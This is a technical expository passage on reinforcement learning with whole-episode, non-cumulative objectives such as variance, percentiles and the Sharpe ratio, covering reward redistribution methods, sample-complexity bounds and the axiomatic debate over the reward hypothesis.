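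The best policy has to remember the first reward, because it gambles after a 1 and plays safe after a −1. It averages −0.15. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Cui and Yu's method produces a policy that always plays safe and averages −0.5.

Part of that gap comes from how the end of the episode is treated. The published values fit a calculation that counts it as one more reward of 0, so a win of 1 can't count for more than 0. Without that cap, the method would always gamble and average −0.2. That narrows the gap, but −0.2 is the best any policy can do if it ignores the first reward.

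Tang and colleagues discuss the same distinction. They say that their version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, effectively optimizes the score of the average rewards rather than the average of the scores, and they regard both as valid objectives for different purposes. The first is a poor choice for the passenger. If each of a ride's four steps has a reward of 0 or 6 with equal probability, every step averages 3, so the variance of the averages is 0, even though the average variance within a ride is 6.75. To optimize the average score, Tang and colleagues suggest learning the whole distribution of scores, which they leave for future work. Using the change in score as each step's reward already optimizes the average score, but it requires the larger state.

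### What happened in training

Most of the experiments compare a whole-episode score with a standard reward that approximates it. In one test of rewarding each step with the change in the score, a simulated lunar lander had to land in random wind without ever going too fast. The objective was the usual return minus a constant times the lander's top speed. The comparison program was instead penalized at every step in proportion to the square of its current speed. Across a range of penalty sizes, with five trained agents for each, the program with the top-speed objective consistently found a better trade-off between return and top speed. A penalty at every step also penalizes speeds below the peak, which don't affect the real objective.

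Tang and colleagues trained a similar lander on its discounted return minus the variance of its step rewards. The lander stayed in the air until the episode ended, because a good landing brings a large reward and a crash brings a large penalty, and either would raise the variance. When they trained a simulated one-legged robot to maximize its smallest reward, the robot stopped using its motors and fell over, because the smallest reward usually reflected the penalty for moving. Optimizing these scores directly revealed that the designers had chosen the wrong ones.

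For the minimum, Cui and Yu tested their modified equation on two classic control tasks and two routing problems. On the control tasks, it performed competitively, using different strategies from the usual ones. In a wireless network, it learned noticeably faster and more steadily than an earlier method that updated its values only after complete episodes. Their guarantee covers only deterministic environments, so a fair comparison with rewarding each step by the change in score must be deterministic too. *Tackling Decision Processes* reports such a comparison on 30 random grids with fixed rewards. Rewarding the change gave slightly better final results on average, and the two methods trained equally fast.

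The results for the Sharpe ratio are less encouraging. Both groups trained agents to divide money among 11 sector indices of the US stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. The older approach uses an approximation, the *differential Sharpe ratio*, as the step reward. In the first group's experiment, rewarding exact changes in the Sharpe ratio instead raised the ratio in the training years from 10.51 to 13.33. In the test years, the exact reward scored 0.51 and the older approach 0.53. The agents had overfitted to the training years, so the more exact objective made no difference on new data.

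Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison and added their own method.

| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test years | Standard deviation across five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Paying the change | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Modified recursion of Tang and colleagues | 1.12 | 0.92 |

The lead of 0.64 over rewarding each change in the Sharpe ratio is smaller than either method's standard deviation, so five runs can't settle which is better. Tang and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.9 in their training settings. If they also used it for the method that rewards changes, its rewards no longer added up to the Sharpe ratio, which would have put it at a disadvantage.

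Rewarding each step by the change in score did best on search problems, where the agent repeatedly modifies an object and only the best version it finds matters. Suppose the value being minimized goes from 10 to 12, then to 7, then to 9. The ordinary rewards are the reductions in this value, −2, 5 and −2, which add up to 1. If the score is instead the best value so far, the rewards are 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the full improvement of 3. The agent is no longer penalized for making the object temporarily worse on the way to a better version, and it doesn't have to learn when to stop.

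The main test in *Tackling Decision Processes* was to reduce the number of nodes in diagrams that represent quantum computations. Ordinary PPO needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance as agents scored on the best diagram they found, even though the settings had originally been chosen for ordinary PPO. Those agents also kept trying a wider variety of actions. On five tasks of preparing quantum states, their performance averaged over training was 3% to 62% higher than ordinary PPO's. On five tasks of designing error-correcting codes, there was practically no difference.

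These gains came with fairly short episodes, such as 20 steps for the diagrams. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* reports that learning started slowly when episodes ran to many hundreds of steps. A possible reason is that an untrained agent mostly makes the object worse, so it almost never beats the best version so far and receives zero reward at nearly every step.

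## Assigning credit when the score arrives once per episode

Any score of a finished episode can serve as an objective, but an agent that receives only that score has to find out which of its actions raised it. How much this slows learning depends on the episode's length and on how the score combines the steps.

### The same number multiplies every action

Let f(τ) be any score of a complete episode τ, and let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy. The average score is

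J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) f(τ),

where, as before, the policy affects only the probabilities. The slope of J is therefore Σ f(τ) ∇P_θ(τ). The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over episodes:

∇J(θ) = E[f(τ) ∇ log P_θ(τ)]

The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ and have no slope. Only the policy's terms remain:

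∇J(θ) = E[f(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)]

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and hₜ is what the policy sees at that step, which may include a memory of earlier steps. Each ∇ log π term is an unscaled nudge like those in the parcel example. The agent plays an episode, receives the score, and multiplies every nudge by it. The agent needs no model of the environment and no formula for how f changes, so a percentile works as well as a sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the formula for a score that is the sum of hidden step rewards and traces it to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992.

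With visible step rewards, the agent could drop the rewards that came before an action when assigning credit to it. It can't do this when the whole score arrives at the end. It can still subtract a *baseline*, a number that does not depend on the chosen action, such as the average score of recent episodes. This leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason that dropping past rewards did. Subtracting a baseline helps a lot if scores hover around 1,000 and vary by 10, but it doesn't remove the variation caused by the agent's other actions in the same episode.

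### A hundred choices and one total

Suppose an episode consists of T independent choices. Each right choice adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1. The agent begins by choosing at random. If the policy has a separate parameter for each choice, the nudge is +½ after a right choice and −½ after a wrong one.

The update for one choice is its nudge multiplied by the score. The choice's own contribution to the score always adds ½ to this product, since ½ × 1 and −½ × −1 are both ½. The other T − 1 choices add noise with mean zero and standard deviation ½√(T − 1). Averaging over N episodes divides that standard deviation by √N, so the average update is twice the remaining noise once N reaches 4(T − 1).

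| Choices per episode | Average update for one choice | Standard deviation in one episode | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 36 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 15.8 | 3,996 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 50.0 | 39,996 |

The effect of one choice stays the same while the noise grows with the square root of T, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to T. It grows no faster than that because each episode provides data about every choice.

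If the agent saw each +1 or −1 as it happened, and credited each choice with that reward alone, it would know which option was better after trying both once. Crediting each choice with the reward-to-go would help less, because that removes only the noise from earlier choices. The first choice would still have all of its noise, while the last would have none.

### Scores that most actions cannot move

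Every choice affects a score that is a sum, but changing one choice can leave a percentile unchanged. In the earlier example, a program assigns 100 jobs to machines, and its score is the 95th percentile of their delays. Suppose a job is delayed 10 minutes on the right machine and 30 on the wrong one. The score is then 10 if at most five jobs are slow and 30 otherwise. Moving one job to the other machine changes the score only if exactly five of the other 99 jobs are slow. If the score is the longest delay, moving one job changes it only if all the other 99 are quick.

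| Share of jobs on the wrong machine | Chance that one job changes the 95th percentile | Chance that one job changes the longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 10²² | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 20% | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 4 billion |
| 10% | 3.6% | 1 in 34,000 |
| 5% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 37% |

An untrained program that assigns jobs at random scores 30 in every episode. The baseline is then also 30, so every update is zero. Even when only 20% of jobs go to the wrong machine, the score differs from 30 in about one episode in 50,000. The average delay, by contrast, changes by 0.2 minutes with every job.

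The percentile is a much better training signal once the program is nearly good enough. At 5% slow jobs, the average effect of one job on the percentile is 0.37 standard deviations of the score, compared with 0.46 for the average delay. Most of the difficulty is therefore in reaching that point, and training on the average delay first might help. The problem is also less severe when delays vary continuously, because some job's delay always equals the percentile, though changing any other job's delay still has no effect unless it crosses that value.

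Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that no method can avoid the difficulty for one score of this kind. They study agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes with one score each. In their hardest case, each step succeeds or fails, and the episode scores 1 only if every step succeeds, so the score is the minimum of the step values. With H steps, any method may need a number of episodes proportional to 2ᴴ, which is about a million for 20 steps and about a trillion for 40. This holds even when the environment is deterministic and the records include the best policy's actions reasonably often.

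### Spreading the score over the steps

*Reward redistribution* trains a model on finished episodes to estimate how much each step contributed to the final score. A standard algorithm then uses these estimates as the step rewards.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known early method. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to forecast the final return after every step. Each step's reward is the change it makes to the forecast. These changes add up to the last forecast, and a correction at the end adds the difference between that forecast and the true return. The arithmetic is the same as for rewarding changes in a running statistic, but a forecast can change long before the score does. For example, an agent can receive a reward as soon as it picks up a key if keys usually lead to opened doors.

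In the example with T choices, a perfect forecast is the running total, because the remaining choices average zero. The forecast changes by the original +1 or −1 at each choice, so the noise disappears. But the network has to learn the forecast from the same final scores. Each episode gives one equation, and there are T + 1 unknowns (the effect of each choice and a constant), so 100 choices require at least 101 episodes. That is fewer than 396, and the answer is exact if the scores contain no other noise, but the number of episodes still grows in proportion to T.

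Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged, because every episode keeps its total reward. They also show that in the ideal redistribution, the expected reward after the current step is always zero, so an agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. This generally requires rewards that depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. A poor forecast still preserves the total, but it can place misleading rewards at intermediate steps. Giving the entire reward at the last step also preserves the total, so the guarantee is little help in predicting how fast an agent will learn.

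*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* tests its method on three small tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of an older method. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a 15 × 15 grid. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other start gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The moves after the second are random and don't affect the reward. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned this task much faster than the alternatives, which included temporal-difference methods and reward shaping, and its lead grew exponentially with the delay.

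The results on 52 Atari video games were less one-sided. The comparison was with PPO, trained for 200 million frames per game with three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and slower in 20. Its final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23. If each game were a coin flip, RUDDER would win at least 29 about a quarter of the time. The clearest gains came in four games, including Bowling, that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because their rewards are delayed. They say the method may not help when rewards arrive promptly, since training the LSTM takes extra time, and that it has trouble with very long sequences.

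A simpler approach skips the forecast and looks for step rewards that add up to the score. The model assigns a reward to each state and action, and training minimizes the squared difference between the episode's score and the sum of those rewards. Computing that sum for every update is slow when episodes have 1,000 steps. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, instead draw K steps at random and multiply their sum by T/K. They show that this adds a penalty to the original loss:

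penalty = T² × (variance of the step rewards within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

For T = 1,000, the variance is multiplied by a million when K is 1, by about 14,600 when K is 64, and by zero when K is 1,000. At K = 1, the best solution divides each episode's score equally among its steps, so each state-action pair receives the average share over the episodes in which it occurs. Larger values of K let the rewards differ more from step to step.

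Ren and colleagues used K = 64 on robots learning to walk and run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and 30 runs per task. Their method generally learned faster and ended with better policies than four others, including RUDDER and equal division. It also beat a version without the penalty in most tasks. With one score per episode, many sets of step rewards fit the data, and the penalty favours the smoother ones.

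Recent methods mostly change how the model assigns reward to steps. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) argues against discounting because discounting gives more credit to actions close to the reward, whether or not they caused it. Its alternative builds a graph of which events explain which others and moves the reward back along the graph, keeping the total fixed. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the idea to conversations, using a measure of progress that is zero at the start and at the end. If progress after each of three turns is 0.2, 0.7 and 0, and the final reward is 1, the turns receive 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's rule to segments of a language model's answer.

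None of this helps until the scores vary. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) reimplements RUDDER for a small repair-and-delivery task. Its LSTM has only 16 hidden units and starts training once the agent has stored more than 256 episodes and seen at least two different returns. In the job example with random assignment, the agent would in practice never see two different returns.

### When the score is not a sum

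The least-squares methods assume that the score is close to a sum of separate step rewards. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and give examples where it is reasonable, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes. But their experiments can't test the assumption. Ren and colleagues hid the standard step rewards of each robot task and gave the agent only their sum at the end of the episode, so a perfect decomposition always existed.

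Splitting the score into separate step rewards can fail even on a two-step ride. The road sets the first step's value to 5 or 1 with equal probability, the agent chooses 5 or 1 for the second, and the score is minus the variance of the two. Matching values score 0 and different values score −4. If the agent starts by choosing at random, the sum of step rewards that best fits the scores is −2 for every ride. Either choice matches the first value half the time, so both get the same reward and the agent learns nothing.

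A larger state again solves the problem. If the state at the second step includes the first value, a reward of 0 for matching it and −4 otherwise fits every ride exactly. But a larger state adds more step rewards to estimate. RUDDER's forecast depends on everything the LSTM retains, so it doesn't need the larger state. The forecast would stay at −2 after the first step and move to 0 or −4 after the second. The policy would still need the first value as an input to use this information.

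Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single sum of rewards with several sums. Their method, LR4GPM, learns several rewards for each step, totals each one separately, averages the totals over episodes, and feeds the averages into a learned polynomial meant to approximate the overall metric. It alternates between improving this approximation and training the policy on it with a modified PPO. The approximation only has to be good near the current policy, because it is refitted as the policy changes.

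The hardest test was a driving simulator from a 2020 competition. The metric there was

0.4 × safety × (1 − time used) + 0.1 × lane keeping + 0.5 × distance covered,

with each part scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Safety is the share of missions completed without a serious infraction, and time used is an average. Multiplying two averages makes the metric a statistic over episodes. Suppose one run succeeds but uses all its time, and another crashes immediately. Each run on its own scores 0 on the first term, but the averages are ½ and ½, which gives 0.4 × ¼ = 0.1.

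Qian and colleagues ran each method with 20 random seeds. LR4GPM did better than PPO trained on the hand-made rewards of the competition's winner and runner-up, and better than a version that learned one scalar reward. A REINFORCE-like method that used the metric directly did poorly. Qian and colleagues attribute the scalar version's weakness to the metric not being a sum. That is plausible, but using several rewards and a polynomial also gives the model more freedom to fit, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

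They also ran LR4GPM on four MuJoCo tasks where the metric was the discounted sum of the hidden rewards. It nearly matched a PPO agent that received the reward at every step on three of them, and did better on the fourth, where the original rewards were sparse. This suggests that when a good decomposition exists, having to learn it need not reduce performance much.

### Bounds on the number of episodes

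Theorists have worked out how much an agent loses by seeing only one score per episode, mostly under the same assumption that the score is a sum of per-step rewards. Efroni and colleagues treat each episode as one noisy equation. The agent knows how often it took each action in each state, and the score is the sum of those counts, each multiplied by its unknown reward. The algorithm estimates the rewards by least squares and adds an incentive to try actions whose rewards are still uncertain.

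Efroni and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total expected reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, one version of their algorithm has a regret of order SAH√K when the environment's probabilities are known, so the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. The best possible regret with visible step rewards is of order H√(SAK), which is smaller by a factor of √(SA), even though that bound is for the harder problem where the probabilities are unknown. They leave open whether a better algorithm could close some of the gap. The first version is too slow to compute in general. The practical version, which also learns the probabilities, has a regret of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K. They warn that plain policy gradients have no such guarantee, and that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with H when good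 episodes are hard to find by chance.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, weaken the feedback to a yes or no at the end of each episode. They assume that the chance of a yes is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped function of z, where z is a weighted sum of the episode's features. Even if each step adds a separate amount to z, the best policy may depend on earlier steps as well as the current state. Suppose the last action is a choice between leaving z alone and a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 at even odds. The gamble raises the chance of a yes if z is negative and lowers it if z is positive, so the best choice depends on what z has reached by then.

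| z before the last action | Chance of success if z stays the same | Chance of success with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 86% |
| −3 | 5% | 14% |

An agent that is ahead should play safe, and one that is behind should gamble. Its state must therefore include the total so far.

Over N episodes, the regret of their main algorithm grows like √N, but finding the policy it calls for may take too much computation. Under extra assumptions, they give an efficient algorithm, but its regret grows faster, like N^(2/3). Both bounds get worse when the S-curve is flat. At z = 5 the curve is about 38 times flatter than at z = 0, so nearly every episode succeeds and a slightly better one usually gets the same score. The job scheduler faced an extreme version of this problem.

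For a sum of step rewards between 0 and 1, Ren and Xie show that an agent needs on the order of H⁴/ε² recorded episodes to come within ε of the best total, multiplied by a number that measures how well the records cover the best policy's actions. They prove that no method can improve on the dependence on H and ε, apart from logarithmic factors. This is one factor of H more than with visible step rewards, in line with the factor of T in the example with independent choices. Their algorithm fits hidden step rewards with the same squared loss as the redistribution methods, but it also fits a value function and treats poorly covered actions pessimistically. Comparisons between pairs of episodes, which are easier to collect than scores, lead to the same dependence on H.

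Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that collect their own episodes. They scale rewards so that an episode is worth at most 1, and reach a bound of order H³/ε², multiplied by measures of how complex the environment and the models are. They also show that redistribution can fail completely if the step rewards are fitted first and used for planning afterwards. A wrong reward model can keep the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model, so Chen and colleagues fit rewards and values together.

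The other result shows that learning can be hard even when the score is a plain sum of step rewards. In a problem with two steps and known dynamics, where the reward is a curved function of d features, an agent that sees only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in d. If it sees the reward at each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. So short episodes and an additive score guarantee easy learning only if the possible step rewards are also simple enough to recover from their total.

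### Separating luck from skill

Another approach keeps the score undivided and tries to subtract the part due to luck. *Quantile Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this by estimating the full distribution of returns for each action. The method still aims for the highest average return and uses the percentiles only to reduce noise.

Suppose an agent currently picks each of two actions half the time. One adds 1 to the return, the other adds 0, and chance then adds anything from 0 to 100. The agent takes the better action and gets 21. The average return is 50.5, so an ordinary baseline gives the action a credit of 21 − 50.5 = −29.5 and makes it less likely. Quantile credit assignment compares the two actions at the same percentile. The better action's returns run from 1 to 101, so 21 is at the 20th percentile, where the other action would have returned 20. The baseline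 is the average of 21 and 20, and the credit is 21 − 20.5 = +0.5. In this example, the better action gets +0.5 and the worse one −0.5 however lucky the episode was. If luck affected the two actions differently, some noise would remain.

Mesnard and colleagues prove that the average update stays correct if the percentile curves are exact, and that the credit is never noisier than with the average return as baseline. An ordinary baseline can be badly wrong and still leave the average update correct, so exactness matters more here. But an agent with exact curves would already know each action's average return, and so which action was better. Any practical benefit must therefore come from approximate curves, and has to be tested by experiment.

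One of their tasks has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first, collects ten apples in the second, and can open a door in the third for a reward of 1 if it has the key. Each apple is worth −8 or 8.2 at random, so the apples add noise with a standard deviation of about 26. An ordinary policy gradient never learned to take the key. An agent that learned the return distribution but used only its mean as the baseline made some progress, and quantile credit assignment did much better. That comparison shows that the gain came from the luck-dependent baseline as well as from learning a distribution. (All results are medians over 20 seeds.)

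The return can be a poor measure of luck, so Mesnard and colleagues also built a version that uses what the agent observes later in the episode. For example, heavy rain explains a slow drive home on any route. In the three-room task, this version matched an earlier method that also uses later observations. When the middle room instead gave random rewards whatever the agent did, the earlier method failed and both quantile methods succeeded.

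The third task required the later observations. The agent chose between two coloured squares, one worth 1 more than the other, and received the chosen square's value plus random noise between 0 and 5. The next room showed a colour that revealed the amount of noise. The version that used later observations came close to the maximum of nine correct choices per episode. The ordinary policy gradient stayed at 4.5, the same as guessing, and quantile credit assignment based on the return alone was only slightly better.

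## What a reward on states and actions can and cannot rank

Methods for spreading a score over steps assume that the score already captures what the designer wants. Under the reward hypothesis, a reward can always capture this. Richard Sutton, who put the hypothesis into words in 2004, claimed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means that it is a single number, not a list.

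This wording leaves open what the reward may depend on, and whether the reward has to rank every policy correctly or only rank the right one first. Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis comes from different answers to these two questions.

### One number or several

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make the broader claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. For example, an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion to collect more. In their view, a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". They acknowledge methods designed for several objectives or for risk, but prefer a solution to the general problem because it would also solve the special cases.

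In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) answer that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, so an agent built for lists can also handle a single reward, but not the reverse. They also object that a weighted sum misses some sensible compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and comfort. A passenger who judges each ride by its worse score would choose the third, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5.

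The example depends on judging each ride separately. For a passenger who cares only about averages over many rides, a coin flip between the first two policies gives (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both averages. But no single reward can reproduce the passenger's ranking if they rank policies by the worse of their two averages, because the coin flip then scores 5 while the two policies it mixes score 0 each. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking built from several average rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking.

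Adding a second number lets an agent rank policies by variance, which no score for a single episode can do. If one entry in the list is the return and the other is its square, their averages determine the variance, so the agent can combine them to rank policies. A scalar reward can, however, express the "risk-averse utilities" of Silver and colleagues if the phrase means the average of a fixed function of the return, as long as the state includes enough memory.

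Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal could combine animals' separate drives, such as pain, which demands an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. But a reward may depend on the state, so the weights on pain and hunger could change from one moment to the next. Their argument about changing goals is stronger. When the weights change, an agent that has only seen the combined reward has to learn again from new rewards, while an agent that sees each reward separately can prepare policies for other weights in advance.

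### The axiom that variance breaks

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices among lotteries amount to maximizing the average of some number, called *utility*, attached to each outcome. For a reinforcement learning agent, the outcomes are complete episodes, and each policy is a lottery over them. Their theorem has four axioms. The "variance" column refers to preferring lower variance, and the other two columns refer to preferring a higher value.

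| Axiom | What it requires | Variance | CVaR | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | holds | holds | holds |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | holds | holds | holds |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | fails | fails | fails |
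| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | holds | holds | fails |

The mixing argument showed that variance, CVaR and percentiles all violate independence. Percentiles also violate continuity. Judged by the 30th percentile, a sure 12 is better than a sure 4, which is better than a sure 0. But any mixture of 12 and 0 has a 30th percentile of either 12 or 0, so no mixture is as good as the sure 4 without being better.

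If all four axioms hold, we can assign each episode a utility so that average utility reproduces the ranking, and these utilities are unique apart from their scale and zero point. Subramani and colleagues use this to show that, when an environment has finitely many possible episodes and someone ranks policies only by the lotteries they produce, a ranking that no assignment of utilities reproduces must violate independence or continuity. They wonder whether such objectives are worth pursuing.

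A coin flip between two steady policies matters to someone who has to fix a budget before the flip, because they bear the cost of being wrong either way. A defender of independence can argue that the flip is harmless because the return is certain once the coin has landed, and what might have happened no longer matters. That argument is good only when the person can act after seeing the coin.

Limits on averages break the axiom too. Suppose a robot should earn as much as possible while keeping its average battery balance at zero or above. Policy A earns 5 with a balance of 0, and policy B earns 10 with a balance of −2, so only A is allowed. If each is mixed half-and-half with a third policy that earns nothing and has a balance of 4, the mixture with A earns 2.5 with a balance of 2, and the mixture with B earns 5 with a balance of 1. Both mixtures are allowed, so the one with B is preferred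 and the order reverses. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and shows that such limits can break continuity as well.

### From a utility for each episode to a reward for each step

The four axioms give a utility for whole episodes, which the designer can turn into a reward for single steps by setting each step's reward to the change in utility. That reward may depend on the entire history, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to get a Markov reward.

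Take a step t that can come before either of two continuations, A and B. The axiom requires that putting t in front multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. If γ(t) is 1, a coin flip between "t, then A" and "B" must be as good as a coin flip between "t, then B" and "A". The agent goes through t half the time in both lotteries, and it must not matter whether A or B follows t.

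The reward follows from rearranging the equation. The quantity u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) has to be the same for every continuation A, so it depends only on t. Call it r(t). Then

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which splits the utility into an immediate reward and a discounted remainder, just as the Bellman equation needs. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when such an r and γ exist. Their discount may change from step to step, while the standard problem fixes one discount factor in advance.

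The objective of keeping an episode's peak low satisfies the first four axioms but fails the fifth. Let the utility be minus the peak, and let t be a step with a value of 5. Two continuations with peaks of 4 and 6 differ in utility by 2. Adding t before each one changes the peaks to 5 and 6, which reduces the difference to 1, so γ(t) would have to be ½. Continuations with peaks of 6 and 8 also differ by 2, but adding t leaves both peaks unchanged, so γ(t) would have to be 1, and no single value fits both pairs.

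Bowling and colleagues also apply their result to variance. In their example, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the best policy chooses the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. An agent that can't remember the first reward can't do this. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom, which seems at first to conflict with the mixing argument, and note that a larger state solves it.

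If the state includes the first reward, rewarding a total of 1 ranks the best policy first. However, a reward on states and actions still cannot rank all the other policies correctly. One example is a set of three agents that all pick 1 after a 0, when the objective is the mean minus 3 times the variance.

| What the agent picks after a 1 | Total | Mean | Variance | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
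| 0 | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 or 2, at even odds | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 two times in three, otherwise 0 | 2 one time in three, otherwise 1 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The third agent mixes the behaviour of the other two and scores below both, but an average of their scores can't be lower than both. Memory satisfies the fifth axiom here, but independence still fails.

### Why a Markov reward can't be made cautious

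Economists describe a cautious person as maximizing the average of a concave function of money, one that rises more and more slowly. To build this kind of caution into the reward itself, a designer would need a second Markov reward whose return always equals a concave function of the original return.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 shows that if two Markov rewards have the same discount factor of at least 0.5 and put all trajectories (endless sequences of states and actions) in the same order, their returns differ only by scale and shift: G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b positive. Both rewards therefore rank every gamble the same way. So, with the discount factor fixed, changing the Markov reward cannot turn the return into one of the usual cautious utilities, which are exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions of the return.

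For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and three actions earn 0, 5 and 10. Choosing the 5 forever returns 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10. Choosing the 10 once and the 0 ever after also returns 10. Any other reward that ranks trajectories in the same order must also give these two equal returns. If it assigns x, y and z to the three actions, then 2y = z + x, so y lies exactly halfway between x and z. A cautious reward would need y to be above that midpoint. With a discount factor of 0.5 or more, some sequence of the best and worst actions matches the return from repeating any action in between, so the rewards for the best and worst actions determine all the others.

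Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the lower limit of 0.5 on the discount factor, but it does need some lower limit. At a discount factor of 0.1, rewards of 0, 5 and 10 put all trajectories in the same order as rewards of 0, 7 and 10. The first step at which two trajectories differ always determines their order, because the difference there is at least 3 and all later steps together can offset only about 1.1. The limit hardly matters in practice, since most designers use discount factors of 0.9 or higher.

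Intuitively, the theorem holds because a cautious agent has to know what it has already earned. Suppose its utility is the square root of its total reward, and it can choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10.

| Earned so far | Average utility of the sure 4 | Average utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 10.20 | 10.24 |

Suppose an agent should play safe when it is poor and gamble when it is rich. No Markov reward can require both behaviours if the state is the same whether the agent is poor or rich.

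Under the exponential utility −e^(−G), by contrast, past earnings multiply the expected utility of both options by the same factor, so they don't affect the choice. But with discounting, the stakes shrink over time, so the agent would need to know the time to choose correctly. At the start, it takes the sure 4. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same choice 30 steps later is between about 0.17 for sure and a gamble on 0 or 0.42, and the gamble is better.

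### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 2 covers all trajectories, including those that are impossible in the environment. Skalse and Abate point out that it can fail when restricted to possible trajectories. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, so the state determines the total reward so far. The designer can then set each step's reward to the change in the square root of this total, corrected for the discount, and the new return will equal the square root of the old one.

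They give this exception little weight because the designer would need a detailed map of the environment, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in another one. That objection is fair for a reward written by hand for each branch of the tree, but it doesn't apply to an agent that adds its accumulated reward to the state, which it can do without a map.

The theorem also assumes one fixed discount factor. If the discount can vary between transitions, as Bowling and colleagues allow, a reward can again express exponential utility for an undiscounted sum of non-negative rewards. The designer replaces each original reward r with 1 − e^(−r) and discounts everything that follows by e^(−r). Two rewards of 1 then give 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865, which is 1 − e^(−2), the utility of a total of 2.

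*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, presents its results as a disproof of Sutton's hypothesis. But Sutton's wording doesn't require the reward to be Markov on the environment's original states. Anyone who allows rewards that depend on the past can accept Theorem 2 and still hold that rewards express cautious utilities, although this defence doesn't extend to variance or CVaR.

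### What it means to express a task

Often a designer only needs one policy to rank best, rather than a complete ranking. If that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some Markov reward always ranks it best. The designer can set the reward to 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. In the parcel task, a designer who wants steady deliveries could set the reward to 0 for the goods lift and −1 for the two walking routes.

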